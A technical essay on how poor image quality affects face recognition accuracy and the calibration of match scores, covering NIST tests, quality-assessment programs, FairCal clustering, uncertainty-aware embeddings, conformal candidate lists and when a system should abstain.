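The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* summarises one-to-one results for 503 algorithms, with false match rates fixed at 0.0001 or 0.001 percent. When comparing a carefully posed photograph with a visa photograph, 233 algorithms were more than 99 percent accurate. None reached 99 percent when comparing an unposed photograph, in which the face might be turned or partly covered, with a kiosk photograph. Both types of photograph changed between the tests, and pose changed along with image quality,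 so the results don't isolate the effect of pose or quality.

League tables can hide such differences, because an algorithm can keep its rank while every algorithm in the table gets worse. In NIST results reported by Biometric Update, the algorithm ROC_020 had the fourth-lowest FNMR on mugshots and the fifth-lowest on border photographs, and it ranked in the top ten for border photographs compared with kiosk images. It ranked 14th when the visa photograph showed a face turned by 45 degrees or more.

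Tests like these also understate the risk of false matches. Testers set a new threshold for each type of image to hold the false match rate constant, so all of the loss of accuracy appears as missed matches. If a customer keeps the threshold from the portrait test, the false match rate can change too. The table shows the results for both thresholds in the worked example when both images are poor and the mean genuine and impostor scores move to 0.45 and 0.25.

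| | Sharp images | Poor images, threshold reset | Poor images, threshold kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.359 | 0.559 | 0.359 |
| False match rate | 0.1% | 0.1% | 14% |
| False non-match rate | 0.2% | 86% | 18% |

The second column suggests that the system misses most people but that the matches it reports never become less trustworthy. In the third column, one in seven impostor pairs is reported as a match. Only the third column shows what would happen in a shop that installed the software and left its settings alone.

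### Experiments with damaged images

In *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025) tested ArcFace, with RetinaFace as the detector, and kept the threshold fixed at the value the software's developers recommend. They generated 50,000 artificial faces with StyleGAN3, a program that produces realistic portraits, and used another program to label them by race and gender. In each of 256 repetitions, they drew a gallery of 167 faces and searched it with 167 probe images, of which 83 showed someone in the gallery and 84 did not.

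The researchers altered the probe images in five ways, one at a time, and left the gallery images sharp. Motion blur smeared the image sideways over up to 100 pixels. To lower the resolution, they shrank the image to as little as 1 percent of its original width and height, then enlarged it. They also changed the contrast, raised the brightness and turned the head with an editing program.

Missed matches increased as the image damage got worse, most of all with blur and low resolution. Changes in contrast and brightness had less effect. False positives mostly decreased with damage and peaked near the original quality, though low contrast and high brightness could also produce many. The highest false positive rate was about one-twentieth of the highest missed match rate. The paper's discussion section states that both error rates rise with damage, which contradicts these results.

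Cuellar and colleagues warn that false positives are most likely when the image looks ideal and investigators are least likely to doubt it. But a system also accepts far more genuine pairs when images are good, so a match from a sharp probe image can still be stronger evidence than a match from a poor one. To compare the two, an investigator would need to know what share of genuine pairs and what share of impostor pairs the system accepts at each image quality.

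The experiment probably understates missed matches in police work, because each genuine pair consisted of an artificial portrait and a damaged copy of it, with identical expression, age and camera. It may also exaggerate false positives on clean images, because the researchers used a setting that reduces the variety of the generated faces. They acknowledge that these faces may be less varied than the population. They also let the software compute an embedding even when the detector failed to find a face, which could affect both rates at the worst quality levels.

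Missed matches were more common for Asian and Black women than for other groups, and the gaps between groups widened as the damage increased, while gaps in false positives narrowed. Reporting only one of these error rates could therefore make it seem that damage made the system more fair or less fair, depending on the rate chosen.

### Does low resolution cause false matches?

In *Face Recognition*, slides from a June 2026 talk, NIST's Patrick Grother states that low-resolution comparisons yield false positives. In his example, a comparison of two different people, with image sizes of 32 × 24 and 142 × 142 pixels, produces a high score. He advises against giving neural networks such unusual inputs. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025), a study of how well humans recognise low-resolution faces, also reports that heavy blur or very low resolution in a probe image can increase false positives in a search.

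However, *Automatic Face Image Quality Prediction* (2017) points out that poor images may produce impostor scores as low as those of good images, or lower. In its tests of three face matchers, discarding the images people had rated worst reduced missed matches.

Part of the disagreement may come from whether one or both images are poor. Unrecognisable faces resemble one another but not sharp portraits of strangers, so impostor scores should rise when both images are damaged but not when only the probe is. Cuellar and colleagues damaged only the probe. Grother's example fits this explanation less well because one of his images was much larger than the other, but a single pair can't show how often such errors happen.

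His evidence on pose is broader. As a face turns sideways, the false match rate and false non-match rate both rise at a given threshold. This is the clearest of the three patterns because acceptances and rejections both become less reliable, so a conversion from scores to probabilities learned from frontal portraits will be over-confident about both.

### Lighting and resolution

Cuellar and colleagues' results suggest that low resolution causes more missed matches than bad lighting does, but they simulated the lighting by changing pixel values. They brightened images by adding up to 100 to every pixel on the 0 to 255 scale. At the maximum, skin at 160 became 255 and lost its shading. They never lowered brightness directly, but their lowest contrast setting darkened the picture by multiplying every pixel by 0.25, which turned 160 into 40. A program could mostly reverse this by multiplying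 by four, though some fine gradations would be lost.

Real darkness is harder to reverse because it also brings noise and often motion blur. A frame from an unlit street may combine all three problems, which the experiment either tested separately or left out. Cuellar and colleagues suggest that future work should combine several kinds of damage.

Wu and colleagues' exposure results came from real photographs, but these were high-resolution indoor mugshots with no movement. Together, the two studies give some reason to expect more false matches from bad exposure and more missed matches from low resolution. Neither tested faces filmed at night.

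### Does a threshold carry over to other images?

*Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026) comes closest to testing this question. It degrades good mugshots from the Morph dataset to simulate probes with moderate blur, a moderate loss of resolution (to 18 × 18 pixels) or a severe loss (to 14 × 14). The task is to tell whether the person in the probe is in the gallery, which is what a search threshold is meant to do. The study found that agreement on the top-ranked identity was a better guide than a threshold on the score.

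Probe quality affected performance far more than the composition of the gallery did, and the severity of the damage mattered far more than its type. The researchers chose 18 × 18 pixels because earlier work had found that this resolution affected recognition about as much as their blur setting did. Matching the two types of damage for severity made similar results likely, which limits how far the second finding generalizes.

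A threshold set on one group of people can fail on another, even when the photographs are good. Dai and colleagues' network needed a much higher threshold for people it had not seen in training. Grother reports that, for application photographs of men aged 20 to 35, a threshold with a nominal false match rate of about one in 33,000 gave actual rates for two men from the same region that ranged from one in 24,000 to one in 1,550. The highest of these is about 20 times the nominal rate.

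Scores from different algorithms are even less comparable. Grother uses four algorithms to compare two pictures of John Lennon taken about five years apart. The false match rate in the table is presumably the share of impostor pairs that score at least as high as the Lennon pair.

| Algorithm | Year | Score | False match rate at that score | Grother's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cogent Thales | 2014 | 2,521 | 48% | Failed match |
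| NEC | 2014 | 0.562 | 0.2% | Failed match |
| Idemia | 2024 | 6,803.72 | Under 0.00005% | Strong match |
| Paravision | 2025 | 0.4118 | Under 0.00005% | Strong match |

Paravision's score is lower than NEC's but is far stronger evidence. A customer who upgraded the software but kept the old threshold or conversion would misread every result.

### Do better algorithms solve the problem?

The Lennon comparison also supports the view that modern algorithms have made poor images much less of a concern. Two algorithms from 2014 could not match the pictures, but two recent ones matched them easily. In a second demonstration, Grother put his own 2004 portrait into a gallery with 12 million other people and searched it with 10 current algorithms. They ranked him first, with high scores, from photographs that included one taken in shadow and one with his head turned by 90 degrees. He still lists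 very poor image quality among the remaining causes of error, along with long-term ageing, childhood and injury. One of his hardest photographs did not return him in the top 50, and with another only one algorithm found him, at rank 15. Because the demonstration used only one man's photographs, it can show what is possible but can't provide an error rate.

Biometric Update's *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores* reports that researchers at Johns Hopkins University improved recognition on the low-resolution benchmarks BRIAR, IJB-S and TinyFace. Extreme pose, heavy face covering, motion blur and air turbulence continued to cause errors. A face smaller than roughly 8 × 8 pixels can contain too little texture or shape for reliable matching, but faces in surveillance footage are typically larger. A US Department of Homeland Security study found that commercial systems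 recognised many faces in images that a standard quality tool had rated very low.

Higher accuracy should reduce the number of doubtful results, but it doesn't guarantee that the percentages are right. Suppose a new network has the same score distributions as the old one on sharp images, so both use the formula 60(s − 0.35). On poor images, the old network has means of 0.25 for impostor pairs and 0.45 for genuine ones, while the new network has means of 0.20 and 0.60. With all standard deviations at 0.10, the correct log odds for the new network on poor images are

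[(s − 0.20)² − (s − 0.60)²] / (2 × 0.10²) = 40(s − 0.40)

| On poor images | Old network | New network |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible error rate (equal priors) | 16% | 2.3% |
| Correct probability when the system states 95% | 73% | 49% |
| Correct probability when the system states 99% | 82% | 74% |

The new network makes about one seventh as many errors at its best threshold, but its 95 percent confidence figure is less accurate. This would affect fewer pairs, because scores near 0.399 are less than a quarter as common. So the new network's average calibration error might well be lower, even though an officer who saw "95%" would have more reason to distrust that figure.

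Methods that adapt a network to poor images can also change what its scores mean. Dilaver and Riggan, like the Johns Hopkins researchers, note that further training on low-quality faces often improves recognition of those faces but worsens it for good ones. To address this, Dilaver and Riggan add a small module that uses an estimate of image quality to alter the processing of poor images more than that of good ones. They report better identification and verification on both surveillance and standard benchmarks. But adding the module changes the scores, so the earlier calibration would no longer apply. The developer would have to calibrate the system again and test it on both poor and good images.

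Wiles and colleagues, cited in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, found that larger models and larger training sets tend to improve both accuracy and calibration on unfamiliar images, under standard test procedures. If face recognition follows the same pattern, the newest systems may be less over-confident on poor images than those of 2014. The published face-recognition results can't confirm this, because they report how many people an algorithm recognises and not how often it is right when it gives a particular confidence percentage.

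## Can a system lower its confidence when an image is poor?

A system needs more than the match score to lower its confidence when an image is poor. Developers have tried adding quality scores, groups of similar embeddings, and embeddings that include an uncertainty estimate. Conformal methods instead return a longer list of candidates when a search is doubtful.

### Rejecting images with low quality scores

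The simplest remedy is a program that rates each image and discards the ones below a limit. Grother (2020), in *Face Standardization*, describes a design in which hand-crafted formulas take 11 measurements from a picture and a neural network turns them into a grade from 1 to 5. Newer programs learn from a face-recognition network instead. One of them, CR-FIQA, calculates a certainty ratio for each training image, which is approximately

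certainty ratio = cos θ(own) / (cos θ(nearest other) + 1)

During training, CR-FIQA measures the angle between an image and its own person's centre, and the angle between the image and the nearest centre of anyone else. It then divides the cosine of the first angle by one plus the cosine of the second. A clear image with cosines of 0.8 and 0.2 gets a ratio of 0.67, and a blurred one with cosines of 0.4 and 0.3 gets 0.31. A new person has no centre, so CR-FIQA also learns to predict the ratio from the image alone.

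Babnik and colleagues compared CR-FIQA with BRISQUE, a program that rates how good a picture looks. They used XQLFW, a version of LFW that includes artificially degraded images. Discarding the images that CR-FIQA rated worst reduced missed matches, but discarding those that BRISQUE rated worst increased them.

This kind of comparison is called an error-versus-discard test. *Considerations on the Evaluation of Biometric Quality Assessment Algorithms* (Schlett, Rathgeb and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. Testers give each pair the lower of its two images' quality scores, discard the lowest-scoring pairs step by step, and recalculate the error rate each time. Ngan (2021) gives a small example with eight genuine pairs, three of which the recognition software fails to match.

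| Pairs discarded | Quality of the last one discarded | Had the software matched it? | Missed matches among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 3 of 8 (38%) |
| 1 | 27 | No | 2 of 7 (29%) |
| 2 | 29 | Yes | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| 3 | 32 | No | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 6 | 74 | No | 0 of 2 |

With a perfect quality score, the first three pairs discarded would have been the three errors. Here the last error has a quality of 74, so it stays in the set until only two other pairs remain.

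### What NIST found

NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Quality* tests image-quality scores on border photographs. It compares webcam pictures from airport arrivals with good visa-style portraits and sets the threshold so that 15 accurate algorithms fail to match 1 percent of genuine pairs. It then discards the 1 percent or 5 percent of webcam pictures with the lowest quality scores. Discarding 1 percent could in principle bring the error rate to zero, but some false non-matches remain because quality programs don't always give low scores to the images that cause them. In a second test, on poorer pictures from kiosks, errors remain even after NIST discards 20 percent of the pictures.

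Daon, which makes image-quality software, reports in *Ranked #1 for FATE by NIST* that its program had the best result of 56 in one scenario in August 2025. After NIST discarded 5 percent of the images, the false non-match rate fell from 1 percent to 0.30 percent. In 10,000 genuine comparisons, that means discarding 500 images to remove about 71 of the 100 errors. About 29 errors remain, and roughly 429 of the discarded images would have matched. Progress has been uneven, with programs submitted in 2022 and 2023 still among the top five in several categories, according to Biometric Update's *Daon Pixel in image quality pole positions as paused NIST biometric tests*.

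NIST also found that quality programs are better at identifying the least recognisable images than at finding a larger group of moderately bad ones. That limits their value for calibration, because a moderately bad image can still produce a plausible match score. The test also counts only missed matches, so a good result doesn't show that a program can spot images that cause false matches, such as two over-exposed portraits of different people.

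### How many good images does a quality limit reject?

Many governments use or are considering OFIQ, an open-source quality program developed for Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. It combines its measurements into a unified quality score, an integer that should predict recognition performance, according to Christoph Busch's *Face Image Quality Assessment*. The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, tested OFIQ on 32 million images and found only a weak to moderate relationship between quality and match scores. Biometric Update reports that 23.7 percent of UNHCR's active enrolment images scored below 25, though about 90 percent of those were still usable. A limit of 25 would therefore reject about 213 usable images in every 1,000 checked. UNHCR still saw some value in the limit, because removing the worst images improved results disproportionately.

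But researchers for the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested OFIQ with 16 commercial recognition systems and concluded that its unified score had "extremely limited utility" for the department's uses, according to Biometric Update's *DHS study suggests OFIQ value extremely limited for its biometrics use cases*. Busch, who co-wrote the paper with Schlett, has said that OFIQ does best on NIST's error-versus-discard curves, as reported in Biometric Update's *Face biometrics image quality assessment tool maturing as eu-LISA plans integration*. These findings can both be right, because a program can predict failures better than other programs and still reject too many usable images to be worth using.

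The discard test itself has faults. In *Beyond Error-vs-Discard Characteristic*, Wani, Babnik and colleagues (2026) tested 15 quality programs with four recognition networks on five datasets. Each program discards different images, so after the first step the programs are scored on different sets. The effect of a discard also depends on how many photographs a person has. Discarding one photograph removes 19 genuine pairs if the person has 20 photographs, but only one if the person has two. Testers also usually reset the threshold after each discard to keep the false match rate constant among the remaining images. When Wani and colleagues applied those thresholds to the full dataset, the false match rate often differed from its target by several hundred percent.

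A proposed measure counts each image's errors at one fixed threshold, ranks the images by that count, and checks how well the quality scores reproduce the ranking. FROQ, a program that had the best average rank in the discard tests, ranked in the middle on this measure, and a version of eDifFIQA came first. Discard tests with a fixed threshold, or a fixed mix of genuine and impostor pairs, gave almost the same ranking as the ordinary test, so the ordinary test's changing threshold and mix probably don't explain FROQ's fall. The new measure also considers the order of all the images, while the usual summary covers only the first 30 percent of discards. However, it counts every error against both images in the pair, so a sharp portrait that fails to match a blurred frame is treated as a bad image too.

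Rejecting poor images can improve calibration by removing some of the pairs for which the usual formula is wrong. In the earlier example with 10 percent poor pairs, a pair that scored 0.427 had an 89 percent chance of being genuine on average, but a formula learned from sharp images gave 99 percent. If a quality limit removed nine in ten of the poor pairs and no sharp ones, the average chance at that score would rise to about 97 percent. The formula would still give 99 percent for the remaining poor pairs with that score, although their chance of being genuine would be 82 percent.

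### Letting quality change the conversion

A developer can instead keep the poor images and convert their scores differently. The most direct way is to sort the calibration pairs into categories and fit a separate formula to each, as Mandasari and colleagues did in 2014. Each category needs its own genuine and impostor pairs, and the percentages jump at the boundaries between categories. In the worked example, two pairs that both score 0.427 would get 99 percent and 82 percent if they fell just on opposite sides of the line between sharp and poor.

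Choosing the categories is difficult because each pair has two images, each with its own quality. Wayman (2021) tried combining the two quality measurements using the lower value, the higher value, the ordinary mean, the harmonic mean or the difference. He then divided the pairs into the lowest quarter, the middle half and the highest quarter, and plotted genuine and impostor scores for each group. The best measurement, rule and number of levels all depended on whether the aim was to reduce false matches, missed matches or some combination of the two.

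Logistic scaling can avoid the jumps by including quality in the formula. Suppose q is the average quality of the two images, with 1 for a sharp image and 0 for a poor one. A natural first attempt adds a single term:

log odds = as + b + cq

This raises or lowers the log odds by the same amount at every score, which isn't enough. In the worked example the correct log odds are 60s − 21 for two sharp images and 20s − 7 for two poor ones, so the slope has to change too. Multiplying quality by the score does that:

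log odds = 20s − 7 + q(40s − 14)

The formula is now exact for two sharp images and for two poor ones, but it fails when a poor frame is compared with a sharp portrait. In that case q is 0.5 and the formula gives 40s − 14, when the correct log odds are 40s − 10. At a score of 0.30, it gives a 12 percent chance of a match instead of 88 percent. Adding 4 times the difference between the two qualities corrects the error. Police searches often compare a poor image with a good one, so a formula that used only the average quality would often give police the wrong probability.

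Real measurements don't come with such tidy coefficients. Phillips, Beveridge and Given, in *FRVT 2006 Quo Vidas Face Quality*, modelled the chance that an algorithm would successfully verify a person, using the size of the face, the density of edges in the image and other factors. Edge density alone could change the estimate from about 15 percent to 85 percent, but its effect differed between algorithms and between indoor and outdoor pictures. A developer who adds such a measurement to a conversion would probably have to fit it again after changing the recognition software or moving the camera outdoors. (Their model also estimated something different from a match probability, namely how often the software accepts a genuine pair.)

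If most of the poor images in a calibration set belong to impostor pairs, the fitted formula will treat poor quality as evidence that the two images show different people. The developer can prevent this by giving genuine and impostor pairs the same total weight at each quality level.

### Calibration sets built for one case

Forensic examiners can calibrate scores without a general measure of image quality by collecting pairs of images that resemble those in the case. In a case like Robert Dillon's, an examiner could film volunteers with the restaurant's camera at the same distance and angle, photograph the screen with the same model of phone, and compare those photographs with the volunteers' driving-licence portraits. The pairs would include the effects of the lens, the compression and the phone's photograph of the screen, so the examiner would not have to measure them separately.

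This works only if the examiner knows enough about how the image was made, and it produces few pairs. A realistic set might have only 20 genuine pairs, as in the simulations by Ali that favoured logistic scaling. That is too few to show how often unusual scores occur. If none of the 20 scores falls below a certain value, up to 14 percent of all genuine pairs could still score below it, at 95 percent confidence. Examiners also have to judge which conditions matter. One might match the camera and distance but ignore the season, while another might require the same evening light, and their calibration sets could give different likelihood ratios for the same score.

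### Could clusters of embeddings stand for image conditions?

FairCal clusters embeddings without labels, so the same method might work for image conditions. Salvador and colleagues use K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to divide the calibration embeddings into 100 clusters. K-means places 100 centres, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps.

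For each cluster they take every calibration pair with at least one image in it and fit a conversion by a method called beta calibration. With the score rescaled to run from 0 to 1, its formula is

log odds = a ln s − b ln(1 − s) + c

The two logarithms let the curve bend differently near each end of the scale. If both images of a new pair fall in the same cluster, FairCal uses that cluster's probability. If they fall in different clusters, it averages the two probabilities and gives more weight to the cluster with more calibration pairs.

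Salvador and colleagues measured calibration with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov error. They sorted the pairs by score and kept running totals of the stated probabilities and of the number of genuine pairs. The error is the largest gap between the two totals, divided by the number of pairs. The table shows the average error across demographic groups, in percent.

| Network and test set | One conversion for everyone | FairCal | Separate conversion for each known group |
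|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet (trained on VGGFace2), RFW | 6.37 | 1.37 | 1.18 |
| FaceNet (trained on WebFace), RFW | 5.55 | 1.75 | 1.35 |
| FaceNet (trained on WebFace), BFW | 6.77 | 3.09 | 2.23 |
| ArcFace, BFW | 2.57 | 2.49 | 1.41 |

FairCal greatly reduced the error for the weaker networks and improved their match decisions. On RFW, the share of genuine pairs that the WebFace network accepted at a false match rate of 0.1 percent rose from 11.18 to 20.64 percent. FairCal changed almost nothing for ArcFace, the strongest network. The last column shows that ArcFace's calibration could still improve, so its clusters apparently didn't match the groups closely enough.

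In principle the clusters could represent lighting or blur instead of ethnicity. Deng, Xiong and colleagues found that unrecognisable faces collect in one region, so K-means might well put them in their own cluster. A conversion fitted to that cluster's calibration pairs would assign less confidence to high scores. Dim but recognisable faces are harder to handle, because they should fall near the same person's sharp images and receive the same conversion.

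FairCal's averaging rule also works badly for pairs that match a sharp image with a poor one. Suppose the sharp image falls in a cluster with 9,000 calibration pairs and the poor image in one with 1,000. At a score of 0.30, the sharp cluster's conversion might give 5 percent and the poor cluster's 88 percent. The average, weighted by the number of calibration pairs, is 13 percent, although the correct figure is 88 percent. Fitting a separate conversion to each combination of clusters would be better, but 100 clusters make 5,050 combinations, and RFW provides fewer than 400 calibration pairs on average even for each single cluster.

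Salvador and colleagues tested FairCal across demographic groups, not across levels of image quality. They also dropped any pair in which the detector failed to find a face, which reduced RFW from 24,000 pairs to 23,541 and probably removed some of the worst images. They expect FairCal to need further calibration on substantially different data, and they call calibration for unseen data an open problem. A shop that calibrated only on portraits would have no poor images to use in learning a cluster's score conversion.

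### Embeddings that carry their own uncertainty

Shi and Jain's probabilistic face embeddings use a second network, trained on top of an existing one, to predict a variance for each number in the embedding. The table shows how much one of these numbers adds to the match score, depending on how far apart the two images' values are and how large their combined variance is.

| Difference between the two values | Combined variance 0.01 | Combined variance 0.04 |
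|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 0.3 | −2.2 | 0.5 |

Increasing the difference from 0.1 to 0.3 lowers the score by 4 when the variance is low, but by only 1 when it is high. Uncertain numbers therefore count for less, whether they suggest a match or a mismatch, as they should when an image is poor.

The variances are learned in training, though, and may be wrong for a new camera. A tester could check whether the predicted variance equals the average squared difference across many pairs of images of the same people. The match score also needs a conversion before anyone can read it as a probability, as Neto and colleagues' tests showed.

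Huber and colleagues run a network repeatedly with random parts switched off, a technique called dropout, so they don't need to train a new one. Their formula for the score's standard deviation, Δ, assumes that the numbers in an embedding vary independently, which keeps the calculation simple.

Dropout measures how stable the network's answer is, but a stable answer can still be wrong. If heavy blur moves an embedding into the cluster of unrecognisable faces, repeated runs may all put it there. The spread would then be small, even though the match score would be of little use for identifying the person.

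Huber and colleagues' decision confidence depends on an S-shaped curve around the threshold d:

δ = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(s − d)))

The rule for propagating uncertainty through this curve gives approximately

confidence = 1 − α δ(1 − δ) Δ

The steepness, α, is set to 2 for ArcFace and 5 for the other two networks. Suppose the score's standard deviation is 0.05. A pair exactly at the threshold has δ = 0.5, which gives a confidence of 97.5 percent with a steepness of 2 and 93.8 percent with a steepness of 5. If the threshold is 0.35, a pair that scores 0.65 gets 97.7 and 96.3 percent, respectively. These values can rank decisions usefully, but a decision at the threshold would get more than 90 percent even if it were no more accurate than a coin toss.

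This may also explain why the measure had a fairly low calibration error in Neto and colleagues' tests. If a system is right 98 percent of the time and gives every decision a confidence near 98 percent, the average gap between confidence and accuracy is small, even though the percentages are wrong for the doubtful decisions.

In Huber and colleagues' discard tests, their measure ranked decisions slightly better than the distance to the threshold on Adience, and the improvement was larger on XQLFW. When they discarded pairs by the score's uncertainty alone, MagFace's quality score for the worse image sometimes did better, even though it ignores how the two images compare. So the uncertainty contains information about errors, but a developer still has to convert it into a probability with calibration pairs that include poor images.

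### A candidate list that is long enough

Conformal methods control how often the whole list of candidates fails, rather than giving each candidate a percentage. The user chooses an acceptable risk, such as 5 percent, and the system returns enough images to keep the chance of missing the right person below that limit. *A Step Forward Towards Trustworthy Risk-Aware Facial Retrieval (RA-FR)* applies this approach to face searches.

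The system first turns the probe into an embedding and an uncertainty value u. One version calculates u by dropout, and another trains the network to produce it directly. The length of the candidate list is then

K = κ × u, rounded up

where κ is a constant that applies to every search. If κ is 20, a clear probe with an uncertainty of 0.5 gets 10 images and a doubtful one with an uncertainty of 3 gets 60.

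The developers choose κ with a calibration set of n searches for which they know the right answer. They try many values, and for each they count the share of searches in which the list contains no image of the right person. To allow for luck in the choice of calibration searches, they add a safety margin from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages:

upper limit on risk = observed share of misses + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

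Here δ is the accepted chance that the calibration set was misleading. They then keep the smallest κ for which the upper limit does not exceed the chosen risk. With 1,000 calibration searches and δ at 10 percent, the margin is 3.4 percentage points. For a risk of 5 percent, the lists may miss the right person in at most 16 of the 1,000 searches. With 460 searches or fewer, the margin exceeds 5 percent, so no list length qualifies even if every search succeeds.

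On IMFDB, which has 34,512 images of 100 film actors, the system needed about 10 images on average to reach a 5 percent risk, while ResNet-50, an older network, needed about 30. The researchers then tested the same networks on SCface, the surveillance collection, without training them on it.

| Average list length at 5% risk on SCface | No restoration | With restoration software |
|---|---|---|
| RA-FR's network | 227 | 226 |
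| ResNet-50 | 409 | 388 |

A list of 226 images is a lot for an investigator to check, and it may be less selective than it looks. SCface has 4,160 images of 130 people, or 32 of each. If the gallery contained all the images except the probe, 226 images picked at random would include the right person 82 percent of the time, and about 380 would do so 95 percent of the time. ResNet-50's lists were about that long. This suggests that ResNet-50's ranking helped very little, but it doesn't prove that the ranking was useless, because the safety margin makes the lists longer than necessary.

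ResNet-50's calibration error also rose sharply on SCface, as the previous section described. The researchers report that their full system roughly halved the error there, but it combines a different network with restoration, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. On IMFDB, with the uncertainty that the network produces directly, ResNet-50 had the lowest calibration error of the three networks tested, but it still needed three times as many images because its ranking was poor.

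### What the guarantee assumes

The 5 percent limit depends on the calibration searches and the later ones being independent draws from the same population. A company that calibrates on daytime frames and then searches with night-time ones breaks that assumption, so the limit no longer holds. Returning a longer list for an uncertain probe may reduce the problem, but only if the uncertainty rises enough. The researchers propose adding a detector for unfamiliar images that would adjust κ, but leave it to future work.

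Even when the assumption holds, the limit applies to the miss rate across all searches combined. If one probe in ten is dim, and the lists omit the right person in 1 percent of searches with sharp probes and 41 percent of searches with dim ones, the overall miss rate is 5 percent. A developer could calibrate each lighting condition separately, but under the settings above, each condition would need at least 461 calibration searches of its own.

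The right person must also be in the gallery, and calibration on people who were all enrolled gives no warning when someone isn't.

The guarantee also doesn't give the probability that any one candidate is right. Suppose a list of 226 images has a 95 percent chance of including the right person, and never includes more than one image of him. An average image on the list then has a 0.4 percent chance of being the right one. The chance is usually higher for the first image and lower for the last, but the method doesn't calculate by how much. An investigator who heard that the list was "95 percent reliable" and arrested the man at the top would be making a version of the mistake in the Jacksonville Beach police report.

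### Do restored or brightened images contain false detail?

Restored images can contain false detail, because restoration software has to add detail that the camera didn't record. RA-FR first removes noise and blur with a program called DiffBIR. In one version, a second program, InterLCM, then generates fine detail. *A Step Forward Towards Trustworthy Risk-Aware Facial Retrieval (RA-FR)* calls that step "hallucination" but claims that it preserves the person's identity. However, the tests measured the length of candidate lists and didn't check whether restored faces kept the right features.

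Many different sharp faces could have produced the same small image. A restoration program generates one of them based on the faces in its training data, so the eyelids and nostrils it draws may look convincing but not match those of anyone in the case.

Restoration can still help a network that was trained on clean images and copes badly with noise. The SCface results suggest that it helps ResNet-50 slightly, shortening its lists by 5 percent, and barely helps the better network. Cropping tightly around the face before restoration could make results worse, apparently because it removed surroundings the software needed. Some of the faces were only 28 pixels across.

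Plain brightening is safer because it doesn't invent features, but it can create false edges. If a face in deep shadow uses only brightness values from 0 to 25, multiplying them by ten leaves steps of ten between them, so a smooth cheek can show bands. Programs that learn to brighten pictures from examples may also fill in missing detail, which carries the same risk as using other restoration software.

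Restoring a poor image can make the system overconfident, because the image looks clearer without containing more evidence of who the person is. A quality program may rate the restored image as sharp, and the system will then use the conversion for sharp images. In the worked example, two poor images with a score of 0.427 would get 99 percent confidence instead of 82 percent if restoration left the score unchanged. Developers can avoid this by measuring quality on the original image and fitting the conversion to pairs restored in the same way. Investigators should also see the original, because invented details in a restored face could influence their comparison.

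### When should a system decline to answer?

A system should decline to answer when the expected harm from answering is greater than the harm from declining. If a mistake is 20 times as harmful as sending the case to a human reviewer, the system should decline whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds 1 in 20. It then answers "same person" when the probability of a match is at least 95 percent, answers "different people" when it is at most 5 percent, and declines in between. If false matches do more harm than missed ones, the 95 percent threshold should be higher.

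The rule depends on calibrated probabilities. The table shows the results of applying it to the worked example with equal numbers of genuine and impostor pairs, first using the correct conversion for each kind of pair and then using the sharp-image conversion for all pairs.

| Images in the pair | Correct conversion: declined | Correct conversion: wrong answers | Sharp-image conversion: declined | Sharp-image conversion: wrong answers |
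|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sharp | 0.6% | 0.02% | 0.6% | 0.02% |
| One poor | 10% | 0.3% | 12% | 3.9% |
| Both poor | 67% | 2.1% | 24% | 8.9% |

With the correct conversion, the system declines to answer in two thirds of the cases where both images are poor. With the wrong conversion, it answers most of these cases, and about one in 11 of those answers is wrong. An "uncertain" category therefore gives less protection than it seems to when the system is badly calibrated.

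A fixed limit on image quality is a cruder rule, because the quality a system needs depends on the task. In a search with a prior of 1 in 1,000 for each person, a candidate needs a likelihood ratio of about 19,000 to reach 95 percent confidence. In the worked example, 91 percent of genuine pairs reach that ratio if both images are sharp, 32 percent if one is poor, and about one in 23,000 if both are poor. The system could therefore decline a search with two poor images before it starts, with little loss. The same images could still help if other evidence had narrowed the suspects to two people.

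NIST suggests using a low quality score to trigger a new photograph or a switch to another method, such as fingerprints. A traveller at a kiosk can easily try again, and software that identifies the defect can prompt them to move into the light or face the camera. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 11* (Yang, Grother and colleagues, 2023) reports a NIST test of such software, in which every submitted algorithm had some success at measuring defects. But the DHS study found that another photograph didn't always improve quality enough to justify the trouble. Biometric Update reports that OFIQ showed more promise for choosing the best of several pictures the camera had already taken.

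Police who have only a single frame from a doorbell camera can't retake the picture, so the system should report "image not good enough" separately from "no match". A calibrated non-match is evidence that two people are different, and an investigator may reasonably drop a suspect because of it. A report that the image is not good enough isn't evidence either way, so the investigator should judge the suspect on the other evidence.
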